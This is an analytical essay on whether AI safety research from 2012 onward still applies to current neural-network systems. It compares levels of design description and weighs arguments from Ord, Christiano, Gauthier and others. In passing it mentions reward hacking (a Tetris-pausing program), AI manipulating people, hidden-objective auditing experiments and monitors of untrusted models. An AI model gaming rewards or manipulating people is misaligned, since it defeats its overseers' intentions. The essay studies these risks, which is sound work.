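# What has stayed the same in frontier AI design since 2012, and whether early safety research still applies

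## The question and the background it needs

Since 2012 the most capable AI systems have been neural networks trained by gradient descent. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Gradient descent changes those numbers in small steps, each chosen to reduce the network's measured error. Developers have replaced nearly everything else about the design of these systems, much of it more than once. Research on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, spans the same years, so a good deal of it concerns systems that nobody builds any more.

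In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a neural network, now called AlexNet, on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, about 47,000 times as many. Kimi (2026), the Moonshot brand behind the model, says it works through long software projects with little human oversight. In the same announcement, Kimi ranked it below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose makers publish much less about what is inside them. Closed models are neural networks too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes a large language model, meaning a network that produces text piece by piece, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues,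 2026) refers to the "underlying neural network" that Anthropic trains and deploys.

Early safety research may still apply because the basic design of frontier AI has stayed the same. Anyone who assumed in 2014 that powerful AI would be a neural network trained by gradient descent was right, and results that needed only that assumption should still hold. But the research may instead have depended on designs that are no longer used. For example, a method built around the layout of a 2014 image classifier would not apply to a 2026 language model.

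Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explicitly assumes that the current way of building frontier systems will remain dominant for the foreseeable future, with learning and search as the central mechanisms. It concludes from this that if future systems learn, developers must have an accurate signal of whether a given action was good or bad. Such a premise is a design assumption, something that must be true of a future system for a given piece of safety work to apply to it.

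A wrong assumption about AI design can do harm beyond wasting effort. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the possibility that a technique works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones, and gives people a false sense of security in the meantime.

### Ord's argument from nearsightedness

The worry about aiming work too early is older than today's language models. In July 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when people should work on reducing existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He started from the idea that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to act on it, so an hour of work on it now tends to be worth less than an hour spent later.

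Ord gives the example of a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might learn afterwards that AI was not the most important risk, that she had picked the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Ord faults her for leaving herself more exposed to bad luck than necessary, not for failing to foresee any of this. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

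That figure is a guess, and it combines four ways early work can lose value: it may address the wrong risk, address the right risk in the wrong way, be work that others would have done anyway, or be work that later tools would have made easier. A stable AI design mostly reduces the second loss. If, to use invented numbers, each loss independently halves the value of early work, one sixteenth remains. If a perfectly predictable design removed one of those halvings entirely, one eighth would remain. That is twice as much but still a large discount, so even a very stable design would not refute Ord.

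He also gave reasons for working early, and they pull hard in the other direction:

- Course setting: if a field is heading the wrong way, a correction is worth more the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement: a skill or a better-run organisation pays off over all the years that remain, which is why people usually get their degrees at the start of a career.
- Growth: early labour can produce more labour. Ord thought an hour of building a movement could yield a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it collapse.
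- Serial depth: some work has stages that must follow one another, as each storey of a skyscraper must wait for the one below. If safety needs a long chain of discoveries, adding researchers at the end will not make up for a late start.

Serial depth is the reason that bears most directly on technical research, and the one Ord was least sure of. The business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most. Overall, he advised putting more early effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks for later decades. He allowed exceptions for early technical research that might show whether a risk was credible, or win the subject enough academic respect to draw in many more people. He valued such research for its effect on later work, so it could succeed even if all its technical results went out of date.

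Ord's discount also depended on how far off the risk was. He cited a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, whose median respondent gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The most prominent researchers in the sample said 2050. He therefore expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. Ord's later essay *broad timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. That threshold differs from the survey's, and the range is very wide. But by his median, half the time between 2014 and the arrival of such AI has passed, and researchers in 2026 ought to see the threat more clearly than he could in 2014.

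It is uncertain how much clearer the picture is. Ord points out in the same essay that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the network design behind most current ones. He expects technology to be much the same as today's if the critical systems arrive in 2028, but expects the core technologies to have changed again if they arrive in 2035. He advises people who take the later date seriously to be less keen on approaches tailored to the present.

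### Cotton-Barratt's case for the near scenario

Nearsightedness can also be a reason to do technical work early, if that work is aimed at AI arriving soon. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied to Ord by considering two scenarios. Roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years in the soon scenario, $S$, and in 20 to 70 years in the later scenario, $L$. People in 2015 could foresee $S$ more clearly, so their work would be better suited to it. They were also the only ones who could work on $S$, whereas later generations could work on $L$.

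Cotton-Barratt put this into a formula for the value of a little extra work on the soon problem relative to the later one:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of facing each scenario, and $n$ is the relevance of work done now, which is the term that nearsightedness affects. The term $r$ is the total amount of relevant work that each problem will receive before someone needs the answer. It is inverted because work has diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the effort, so each extra unit of work adds less than the one before.

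He then collected guesses from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses were that the sooner scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much effort. Multiplying gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the sooner problem would be about three times as valuable as work on the later one.

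Nearsightedness has little effect on that result, which is still 2.2 when its factor is set to 1. The conclusion depends on the tenfold difference in effort, for which guesses ran from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, the answer drops to about 0.46, and the later problem becomes the more valuable one to work on. One of the five people who estimated the relevance factor put it at 0.5, meaning that present work would fit the later scenario better. Cotton-Barratt was hesitant to take the outputs at face value, and he built a second model in which early work attracts more work in future. In that model, the later problem was about 50% more valuable. He concluded that neither scenario was orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other, and that people might be putting too little into the sooner one.

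How soon people expect AI to arrive affects how much they should assume about its design. Cotton-Barratt noted that someone preparing for AI soon may have to assume what kind will arrive, so that at least some cases are solved. With more time, a comprehensive approach might be better. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues similarly that safety research on current machine learning methods is more likely to matter if AI arrives soon. Ord has not fully adopted that position. In his July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he wanted a portfolio of work that would hold up whether human-level AI came the next year or after 2040.

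All of these arguments treat how well present work applies to future systems as a single quantity. Finding out what it depends on requires looking at the parts of a system separately.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose someone wants to predict how many minutes a bus ride will take from the number of stops and the distance in kilometres. A tiny network can do this with two layers, or sets of calculations, where the first feeds the second. In the first layer, unit A adds the stops and the kilometres, and unit B subtracts the kilometres from the stops. Each unit outputs its result, or zero if the result is negative. The second layer doubles A's output and adds B's output. For a ride of 4 stops and 6 kilometres, A outputs 10 and B outputs 0, so the network predicts 20 minutes.

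Six multipliers determine that answer: 1 and 1 in unit A, 1 and −1 in unit B, and 2 and 1 in the second layer. These are the network's parameters. AlexNet had 60 million parameters of the same kind.

If the ride took 24 minutes, the prediction was 4 minutes too low. The loss is a single number for how wrong the network was, and a common choice is the square of the error, here 4 × 4 = 16. Raising the multiplier on A from 2 to 2.1 changes the prediction to 21 minutes and lowers the loss to 9. Training means making small corrections like this one to every parameter that affects the error, over many rides.

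Krizhevsky and colleagues drew their neurons the same way in the slides for the 2012 paper. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of other neurons' outputs and passes it through a function. The researchers described the whole network as differentiable, which roughly means that one can calculate how a slight change in an input will alter the output. The same kind of calculation, applied to the parameters, shows which way to adjust each one.

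The bus network's architecture is everything that training doesn't change: the two inputs, the two units, the connections between them, and the rule that turns negative results into zero. For the network to use information from the previous ride, its architecture would have to change, because no setting of the six parameters lets it store information from one ride to the next.

The training recipe is the sequence of training stages and the objective in each. For the bus network it might be a long stage on rides from every city, then a short one on rides from the city in question. Real recipes have become elaborate. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents in unusual detail the recipe for an openly released family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest model first learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over 15.1 trillion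 tokens of text and code. It then trained with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Next, the team used reinforcement learning to train a separate version of the model in each of five domains. In this stage the model acts, for example by using a search engine, a checking program scores the outcome, and the update makes whatever succeeded more likely. The team then merged the five versions into one model and trained it on demonstrations as the final stage.

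### Four levels of description

A level of abstraction is how general or specific a description of a design is. The same system can fit descriptions at several levels, just as one vehicle can be a machine, a car and a particular make of car. For AI systems, four levels are enough to begin with. The most general is close to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data.

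| Level | AlexNet, 2012 | Largest K2-Horizon model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that learns from data | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network trained by gradient descent | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and training recipe | Convolutional network, trained on labelled photographs | Transformer with mixture-of-experts layers, trained on text, then by reinforcement learning and on demonstrations |
| One named model | Five convolutional layers, 60 million parameters | 61 layers, 192 experts in most of them, 379 billion parameters |

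A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

The two systems match on the upper two rungs and share almost nothing on the lower two. The bottom rung varies widely even within a single year. The largest K2-Horizon model uses 8 of its 192 experts for each token, while Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896. V4 Pro, another mixture of experts, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to its model card (DeepSeek, 2026).

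The two readings of the history are compatible because they describe different rungs of the ladder. The target stayed the same on the second rung and changed on the third, and any particular safety result depends on one rung or another. In the bus network, for example, Unit B is inactive whenever there are more kilometres than stops. A safety researcher could build a monitor on that fact, but it belongs to the bottom rung, and retraining the network or adding a unit could undo it. Anyone who has the network's parameters can also calculate which slight change to the inputs would shift the prediction most. This is possible because the network is differentiable, so it is also possible for AlexNet and for the network inside a language model.

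## Why stability alone does not make a level the right one

General descriptions of AI systems last longer than specific ones, whatever happens in AI, because they fit more possible systems. So the fact that a description has lasted is a poor guide to whether safety research should rely on it.

### Levels as nested sets

Think of each level of description as the set of all designs that fit it. Let $C$ contain every neural network trained by gradient descent. Let $M$ contain the members of $C$ that are also transformers, and $F$ the members of $M$ that have 192 experts in most of their layers, as the largest K2-Horizon model does. Now take the frontier system of some future year and call it $X$. If $X$ is in $F$, it must also be in $M$ and in $C$, so

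$$P(X \in F) \le P(X \in M) \le P(X \in C)$$

That result doesn't depend on any fact about AI, so it would hold equally for other technologies. Widening the set to all software cannot lower the probability. Widening it to all physical objects makes the probability 1, but the set is then too broad to be useful.

The inequality applies only when the finer description keeps everything in the coarser one and adds to it. "Transformer" is not a narrower version of "network trained by gradient descent", for example, because someone could set a transformer's parameters another way, such as by trying random variations and keeping the ones that do well.

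Scott Alexander draws the levels as an evolutionary tree in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 shares a recent ancestor with every other chatbot and a much older one with everything descended from the layered networks of 1967. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, and the transformer, from 2017, come in between. Alexander asks which ancestor today's language models will share with the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models will get there, thinks AGI may still come from deep learning. Gary Marcus, another sceptic, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. That hybrid would have parents on two branches, so it would have to be drawn with overlapping sets instead of a tree. Whoever is right, safety research would still apply if it depends only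 on features older than the split between language models and AGI.

Neural networks trained by gradient descent have stayed at the frontier since 2012. That could have turned out otherwise, but the record is less impressive than it looks, because anyone looking back can find a level of description general enough that nothing changed. If developers had dropped gradient descent in 2019, frontier systems could still have been described as software that learns from data.

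Widening a description makes it more likely to still fit as designs change, but can only reduce what we can conclude from it. Anything true of every design in $C$ is also true of every design in $F$, but many facts about $F$ are false of other designs in $C$.

### The triviality objection

One could therefore accept that frontier AI will remain neural networks trained by gradient descent, but object that this is too general to help make a system safe. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives some support to that objection. Byrnes expects a bigger change than the one from recurrent networks to transformers, leading to what he calls brain-like AGI, which would use the same algorithmic tricks as human brains. He counts this as machine learning, but he calls machine learning "a very big category" and thinks the differences within it matter enormously for alignment, the work of getting AI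 systems to do what their designers intend.

Byrnes worries most that language models and brain-like AGI would get their competent behaviour from different sources. A language model first learns to write what a person would have written next, and it picks up human-like habits in the process. In Byrnes's partly made-up example, an untrained network might produce a difficult mathematical proof with probability $10^{-50}$, the same network after training on text with probability 0.1%, and the finished model, after reinforcement learning, with probability 30%. On those figures, text prediction accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability rises. Brain-like AGI would have no text-prediction stage. All its competence would come from pursuing reward, and Byrnes expects that by default it would treat people as things to manipulate.

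Byrnes thinks the safety profile of brain-like AGI would be closer to that of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, than to that of a language model. MuZero and language models are both neural networks trained by gradient descent, so someone who knew only that a future system would fit that description could not tell which of the two safety profiles to expect. Byrnes's forecast may well be wrong, but the objection only requires that both kinds of system be possible.

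Some very general descriptions of AI, such as "a program that runs on a computer", do have consequences for safety. The operators of such a program can restrict the files and tools it can reach, record what it does, and have other software check its output. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, borrows these defences from computer security and treats the AI as an untrusted insider. Much of that work would also apply to designs that nobody has invented yet.

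We can conclude more about a program if we know it learns from data. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) repeats a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to tell types of bug apart on microscope slides. The classifier was remarkably accurate, but the laboratory had made the slides for different bugs on different days, and the classifier was using the size of the air bubbles. Whatever a learning system's architecture, when two rules fit the data equally well, the data cannot show which one people meant.

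Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posed eight research problems at about this level of generality, meant to apply to any system "qualitatively similar to modern machine learning techniques". They wanted solutions that would also hold for far more capable systems, so they rejected any that depended on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

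The DeepMind plan draws more conclusions from the assumption that future systems will learn and search, and no step of its argument mentions transformers. The plan calls for an accurate signal, but developers can give that signal only on actions that come up in training, and producing it will take a lot of resources. The plan therefore also calls for training that seeks out cases where the system fails, and for monitors that need few resources and pass only the most suspicious outputs to a careful reviewer.

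So the triviality objection is wrong as a blanket claim, but it is partly right. These conclusions are mostly about what can go wrong or what developers will have to supply, not how to supply it. For example, Dietterich's bubbles are a reason to want a classifier that notices an ambiguity and asks for help. But when Taylor and colleagues looked for methods that would do this, they found that most assumed either that the candidate rules were very simple or that later cases would resemble the training data. They judged both assumptions far too strong for general use.

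A plan stated at a coarse level can also depend on finer details. The DeepMind plan sets aside "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it learns or reasons while in use, partly because current architectures give up some capacity for long sequential reasoning in order to train on many tokens in parallel. A new architecture might remove that reason without changing the role of learning and search. Checking whether the plan still applied would then require examining the architecture as well as the plan's main assumption.

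### Weighing persistence against usefulness

A result's value depends on how much it would help as well as on how long its assumptions last. A simple way to combine the two is

$$V = p\,u + (1-p)\,s$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the design assumptions still hold when people need the result, $u$ is how useful the result is if they hold, and $s$ is what people can salvage if they don't. Cotton-Barratt's relevance term is a single guess that covers all three.

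Suppose a team can produce one of three results. The coarse result might be a general argument about systems that learn from rewards, the middle one a technique for transformers of any size, and the fine one a detailed tool for a single family of models. The numbers below are invented, and at first $s = 0$, meaning that nothing can be salvaged.

| Result | $u$ | $p$, five years ahead | Value | $p$, ten years ahead | Value |
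|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Fine | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The fine result is worth the most five years ahead, even though its assumptions will probably have failed by then. The middle result is worth the most ten years ahead. The coarse result is the most likely to last in both cases, but it isn't worth the most in either.

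Now suppose researchers rerun the fine result's experiments on whatever design has replaced the old one, and this gives $s = 2$. Ten years ahead, the fine result's value is $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.3$, which is again higher than the middle result's. It would be higher even if the middle result lost nothing when its assumptions failed, since the middle result's value could then be no more than 2. If the middle result's salvage stays at zero, the fine result needs an $s$ of only about 0.8 to beat it, less than a sixth of its original usefulness.

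A lot therefore depends on $s$, which is probably the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. It has to be reduced to account for the resources needed to rerun the work. A new design might also arrive so shortly before the danger that nobody has time to rerun anything.

How the assumption fails also matters, and the DeepMind plan considers two possibilities. If the current approach stalls before AI becomes dangerous, much of the research loses its relevance, but there is also much less danger. If another approach replaces the current one, many of the plans "will no longer be appropriate" while the danger remains. A low $s$ is therefore tolerable if the current approach stalls but serious if it is replaced.

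The formula also oversimplifies by treating the assumption as either holding or failing, when it can fail gradually. A developer can replace a transformer's layers with new kinds a few at a time, and there may be no clear point at which the model stops being a transformer.

### Christiano's case for working on prosaic AI

In November 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for doing safety work on AI much like what already existed. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. People often said it was too early to do useful safety work because no one knew what powerful AI would look like. Christiano answered that if prosaic AGI was plausible, researchers might already know what it would look like.

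His example was an organisation run by reinforcement learning to maximise its profit. While such organisations are weak, shareholders and the law can keep them in check, and everybody may benefit. Once they become much more capable than their owners, nobody has a ready way to make them serve the shareholders' actual interests, because the training rewards an easily calculated number. Developers could hold their systems back for safety, but anyone who held theirs back less would gain an economic advantage.

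Christiano thought the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as architecture and optimisation method. Most were still research ideas that nobody knew how to turn into code, so not knowing those details wasn't what held them up. He also put a limit on how much knowing them would help. Even if each possible design needed a completely different approach, a researcher could work on the most likely design. If that design has probability $p$, knowing the actual design in advance would make her work at most $1/p$ times as valuable.

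Setting $s = 0$ in the formula gives the limit, since a result worth $u$ to someone who knows the design is worth $pu$ to someone who does not. For the fine result in the example, the limit is 2.5 times at five years ahead and 10 times at ten years ahead. The limit is more reassuring when there are fewer plausible designs, and Christiano expected the critical details to be large architectural choices, of which there are few. The limit applies to expected value, and he acknowledged when a reader questioned it that an unlucky researcher may have far less impact than she would have had if she had known the design.

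He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, which is not high. His argument also relied heavily on two other considerations. He guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, because fewer people would have worked on alignment by then, and that AI arriving that soon was more likely to be prosaic. He also thought that whatever AGI people eventually built would probably share techniques with prosaic AI, and the problems those techniques cause. In the formula, he was claiming that $s$ is well above zero.

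Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano doubted that anyone could be confident of this, since it is a claim about every possible solution. If it were true, he wanted to know early, because people would then have to rely on coordinating about what to build.

He thought superhuman prosaic AI would most likely be trained by reinforcement learning, whereas today's language models are first trained for a very long time to predict text. The case for studying existing techniques still holds, because it did not depend on such details. But the profit-maximising organisation is a less direct model of a system that begins by imitating people, and if Byrnes is right about what imitation does, that difference matters for safety.

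### Gauthier's paradigmatic gap

Jon Gauthier, a machine learning researcher, challenged this kind of reasoning in 2018, with Christiano's case among those he had in mind. He worried that work on current systems might be tied to the tools and procedures engineers happened to use to build them, a danger he called a "paradigmatic gap".

Gauthier's comparison was with city horses. New York had more than a hundred thousand of them in the 1890s, and their manure attracted flies that helped spread typhoid. A planner could have tried to reduce the number of horses, which would have stalled the city's growth, or to find better ways to clean up after them. He says he would have voted for cleaning up. Then cars replaced the horses and brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which no expert on manure could have prepared for.

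When cars replaced horses, the problem of manure vanished. Collisions remained a problem, but airbags and stop lights look nothing like the measures people took against runaway horses. Gauthier thought that problems in AI could likewise disappear or come to need different solutions. For instance, specifying rewards for complicated tasks might stop mattering if systems no longer learned from rewards. He discussed nine features of machine learning, including learning from rewards, and expected most of them to be obsolete within decades. He accepted that the most philosophical safety research would survive such a change, but doubted that the more technical work would.

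Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, who both worked on safety at DeepMind, took up the argument at a conference in London later that year. They pointed out that someone in the horse era could have invented brakes, stop lights or seat belts for carriages, and that cars would have needed them too. Leike suggested imagining super-fast horses, which might have led a planner to think of roads closed to pedestrians. The planner might also have worried about the effect of high speed on the human body, which turned out not to be a problem. Krakovna and Leike thought a few false alarms were acceptable when preparing early.

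They then gave each of Gauthier's features quick, intuitive scores for how much safety work relied on it and how likely it was to last. They concluded that a significant part of the work was about designing good objectives and did not depend on whether a system learned by gradient descent. But they did rely heavily on reinforcement learning in a broad sense, in which a system acts and receives some kind of reward, and they would have been very surprised if general AI did not fit that description.

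The point about objectives seems to me the stronger half of their reply. -- 

Krakovna and Leike chose the carriage examples with the benefit of knowing that cars had come. A fairer test would take everything people proposed for horses in 1890 and count how much was useful in 1920. A carriage brake, which presses a block against the rim of the wheel, would also be a poor way to stop a car, though the idea of slowing a wheel by friction carries over. Gauthier was talking about devices, while Krakovna and Leike were talking about ideas, so all three can be right.

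### Four things that can transfer

A piece of safety research usually contains several things that may or may not carry over to a new design. The bus network illustrates four of them.

| What transfers | Meaning | Example from the bus network |
|---|---|---|
| A problem | The same difficulty arises in the new system | Predictions go wrong on kinds of ride that were missing from the training data |
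| A concept | An idea still helps people to think about the new system | Sensitivity: how far a slight change to an input shifts the prediction |
| A method | People can carry out the same procedure on the new system, though the findings may differ | Calculating that sensitivity from the parameters |
| A finished solution | The thing itself works without being redone | An alarm that goes off when unit B is inactive |

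The alarm, the calculation and the missing rides are not equally likely to stay relevant. The alarm works only on this particular network, the calculation requires a differentiable one, and the missing rides would be a problem for almost any system that learns from data. Gauthier's problem of collisions transferred, but the finished solutions, which were measures against runaway horses, did not. Concern about a problem can also fade and return. Before chatbots, researchers worried a good deal about systems that exploit loopholes in their objectives, like the program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. That worry later went out of fashion, but Byrnes expects it to return with brain-like AGI, whose rewards programmers would write in code.

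In the example where the fine result recovered its lead, a method transferred. Tim Hua argues that real safety methods could also transfer if the first AI capable of taking over is quite different from today's language models. Tests that look only at a system's behaviour could run on it unchanged. Researchers could also repeat many experiments, such as training the new system to have a hidden objective and seeing whether auditors can find it. This assumes that people can still train the system to do specific things, which is also an assumption about its design, though a mild one. Studies of written reasoning would transfer less well if the new system didn't write out its reasoning.

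Hua also argues that making language models trustworthy could be useful even if none of the techniques work on their successors, because language models will probably help to build and oversee whatever replaces them. The DeepMind plan similarly aims for each generation of aligned systems to help align the next, but it warns that only an aligned model can be expected to try its best at this. Containing a misaligned model may prevent severe harm, but it does not make the model a good safety researcher.

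Rerunning a method doesn't guarantee a trustworthy answer, either. In Hua's example, a personality test that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about how a different kind of AI behaves. The test would still produce a score, but researchers would have to establish again what the score meant.

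## Training by gradient descent, and a weakness found in 2013 that remains

AlexNet and the largest K2-Horizon model are both neural networks trained by gradient descent. Following a single training step helps show how much we can learn about them from that description.

### One training step

In the forward pass, the network computes a prediction, which gives the loss. Backpropagation then calculates how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and every parameter moves a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols,

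$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters and $L$ is the loss. The gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Take the bus network and hold everything fixed except the multiplier on unit A in the second layer, which is now $\theta$. For the 24-minute ride, unit A outputs 10 and unit B outputs 0, so the prediction is $10\theta$. The loss is then $(10\theta - 24)^2$ and its slope is $20(10\theta - 24)$. At $\theta = 2$ the loss is 16 and the slope is −80. With a learning rate of 0.001, the step is

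$$\theta \leftarrow 2 - 0.001 \times (-80) = 2.08$$

The prediction rises to 20.8 minutes and the loss falls to 10.24. A second step takes $\theta$ to 2.144 and the loss to about 6.6. A learning rate of 0.01 would have moved $\theta$ to 2.8 in one step, giving a prediction of 28 minutes, which is equally wrong in the other direction. Any larger rate would have increased the loss.

A parameter deeper in the network affects the loss through later layers, so its slope combines the effects of each step. A small increase in unit A's multiplier on kilometres raises A's output by 6 times as much, because the ride is 6 kilometres long. The second layer doubles that. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (20 − 24) = −8 per minute added to the prediction, so the slope for the multiplier is 6 × 2 × (−8) = −96. Backpropagation does these multiplications starting from the loss and working backwards, and it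 reuses shared factors such as the −8. One backward pass therefore gives the slope for every parameter, using a small multiple of the computation needed for the forward pass.

Unit B outputs zero on this ride and would still do so if its parameters changed slightly. The slopes for those parameters are therefore zero, and the step does not change them.

### AlexNet and V4 Pro on the same step

DeepSeek has published enough about V4 Pro to compare its training step with AlexNet's.

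| | AlexNet, 2012 | V4 Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss | Negative log of the probability given to the right label | Negative log of the probability given to the right next token |
| Source of the slopes | Backpropagation | Backpropagation |
| Update rule | Gradient descent with momentum | Muon for most parameters, AdamW for the rest |
| Examples per update | 128 photographs | Up to 94.4 million tokens |
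| Parameters | 60 million | 1.6 trillion |
| Number format | 32-bit | 32-bit master copies, with much of the arithmetic in 8 bits |

AlexNet and V4 Pro use the same main loss function. Each network gives a probability to every option, and AlexNet has 1,000 options while V4 Pro has about 128,000. The loss is 2.3 if the right option gets 10% and 0.1 if it gets 90%. V4 Pro adds some extra terms, including one for predicting a token further ahead. Its later training stages replace this loss with others, for reinforcement learning and imitating specialist models, but still use gradients to update the parameters.

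V4 Pro's pretraining took fewer updates than AlexNet's training. V4 Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 350,000 updates at the maximum batch size, and somewhat more in practice because training began with smaller batches. Krizhevsky and colleagues went through their photographs roughly 90 times in batches of 128, for a total of more than 800,000 updates. V4 Pro has about 27,000 times as many parameters as AlexNet, and the extra computation in its training comes from doing far more in each update.

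The update rule, or optimiser, has changed more than once. AlexNet used momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous steps to the current one. In the bus example, with a fraction of 0.9, the second step would use 0.9 × (−80) + (−64) = −136 instead of −64, and $\theta$ would reach 2.216 instead of 2.144. Adam, for years the usual choice for language models, also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent slopes. If one parameter's slope is steadily −80 and another's is −0.8, plain gradient descent moves the first parameter 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about the same amount. AdamW adds a separate part to the update, called weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero.

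Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. The gradient of a matrix usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Muon keeps the directions but gives them all roughly equal strength, so that the weak ones also get trained. One could ask whether this is still gradient descent. Write the gradient as $G = U \Sigma V^\top$, where the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the strengths $\sigma_i$. Leaving momentum and weight decay aside, Muon steps along $UV^\top$, and for a small step the loss changes by

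$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \,\langle G, UV^\top \rangle = -\eta \sum_i \sigma_i$$

The strengths are never negative, so a small enough step lowers the loss whenever the gradient isn't zero. With momentum, an individual step can raise the loss, but that was already true of AlexNet. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which covers a later model in the series, treats Muon as "preconditioned gradient descent", meaning that the gradient is reshaped before each step.

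Other developers have made the same change. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes training a trillion-parameter model with a variant of Muon in 2025, and the Kimi team used another variant for K3. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same split as V4 Pro, with Muon for most parameters and AdamW for the input and output layers. The makers of the strongest closed models publish far less about their optimisers, so they may use something different.

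Low-precision number formats are another departure from strict gradient descent. In the later stages of training, DeepSeek rounds the parameters in V4's experts to 4 bits, which allow at most 16 values. Rounding would usually erase a tiny update, so the optimiser keeps a 32-bit master copy of each parameter and updates that, while the forward pass uses the rounded values. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the true gradient would leave these parameters unchanged. Engineers instead calculate the update as if no rounding had taken place, because this works.

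### What would count as leaving this level

A system would leave this level if most of its ability came from something other than gradient steps. It could come from a program that people write by hand, as they did for the chess computers of the 1990s, or from evolutionary search, which tries out changed copies of a network and moves towards those that score best.

Evolutionary search is similar to gradient descent, since its trials can also be used to estimate the slope of the loss. In the bus example, trying $\theta = 1.9$ and $\theta = 2.1$ gives losses of 25 and 9. Dividing the change in loss by the change in $\theta$ gives (9 − 25) / 0.2 = −80, the same slope as before, without backpropagation. But with a billion parameters, a trial that nudges them all in a random direction gives the slope along that direction only, while backpropagation gives a billion slopes at once.

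For a long time researchers thought this ruled the approach out for large models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, adjusting every parameter. They found that it outperformed established reinforcement learning methods in several ways and was less prone to reward hacking, where a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) replies that they had not thoroughly analysed how the models deteriorate as training continues, and finds that the models lose abilities they had before. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution for a different reason. It aimed to make a model's answer to a question match its separate answer about whether it knew, and ordinary backpropagation treats those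 as unrelated examples.

All of this work fine-tuned models that already had most of their abilities from pretraining by gradient descent. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) also tested pretraining and found that it needs large populations of changed copies, so the two-trial methods, which use less compute, are unsuitable. As far as developers have disclosed, nobody has built a frontier system this way.

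A harder case is a system that learns without changing its parameters. V4 Pro can take in a million tokens, so a user can give it the manual for an unfamiliar programming language and it can start writing in that language. A rough test is to imagine resetting the parameters to random values while keeping the manual, the notes and the tools. Today's systems would produce gibberish, because their ability to use a manual also came from gradient descent. If a future system kept most of its ability, it would fall outside the level.

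Some of these departures would matter more for safety research than others. A network fine-tuned by evolution is still differentiable, so methods that calculate its sensitivity to small changes in the input would still work, though they might not work on a hand-written program.

### What fitting implies for safety

In gradient descent, a model's behaviour affects the updates to its weights only through the loss on training examples. Many of safety researchers' concerns follow from this, whatever the architecture.

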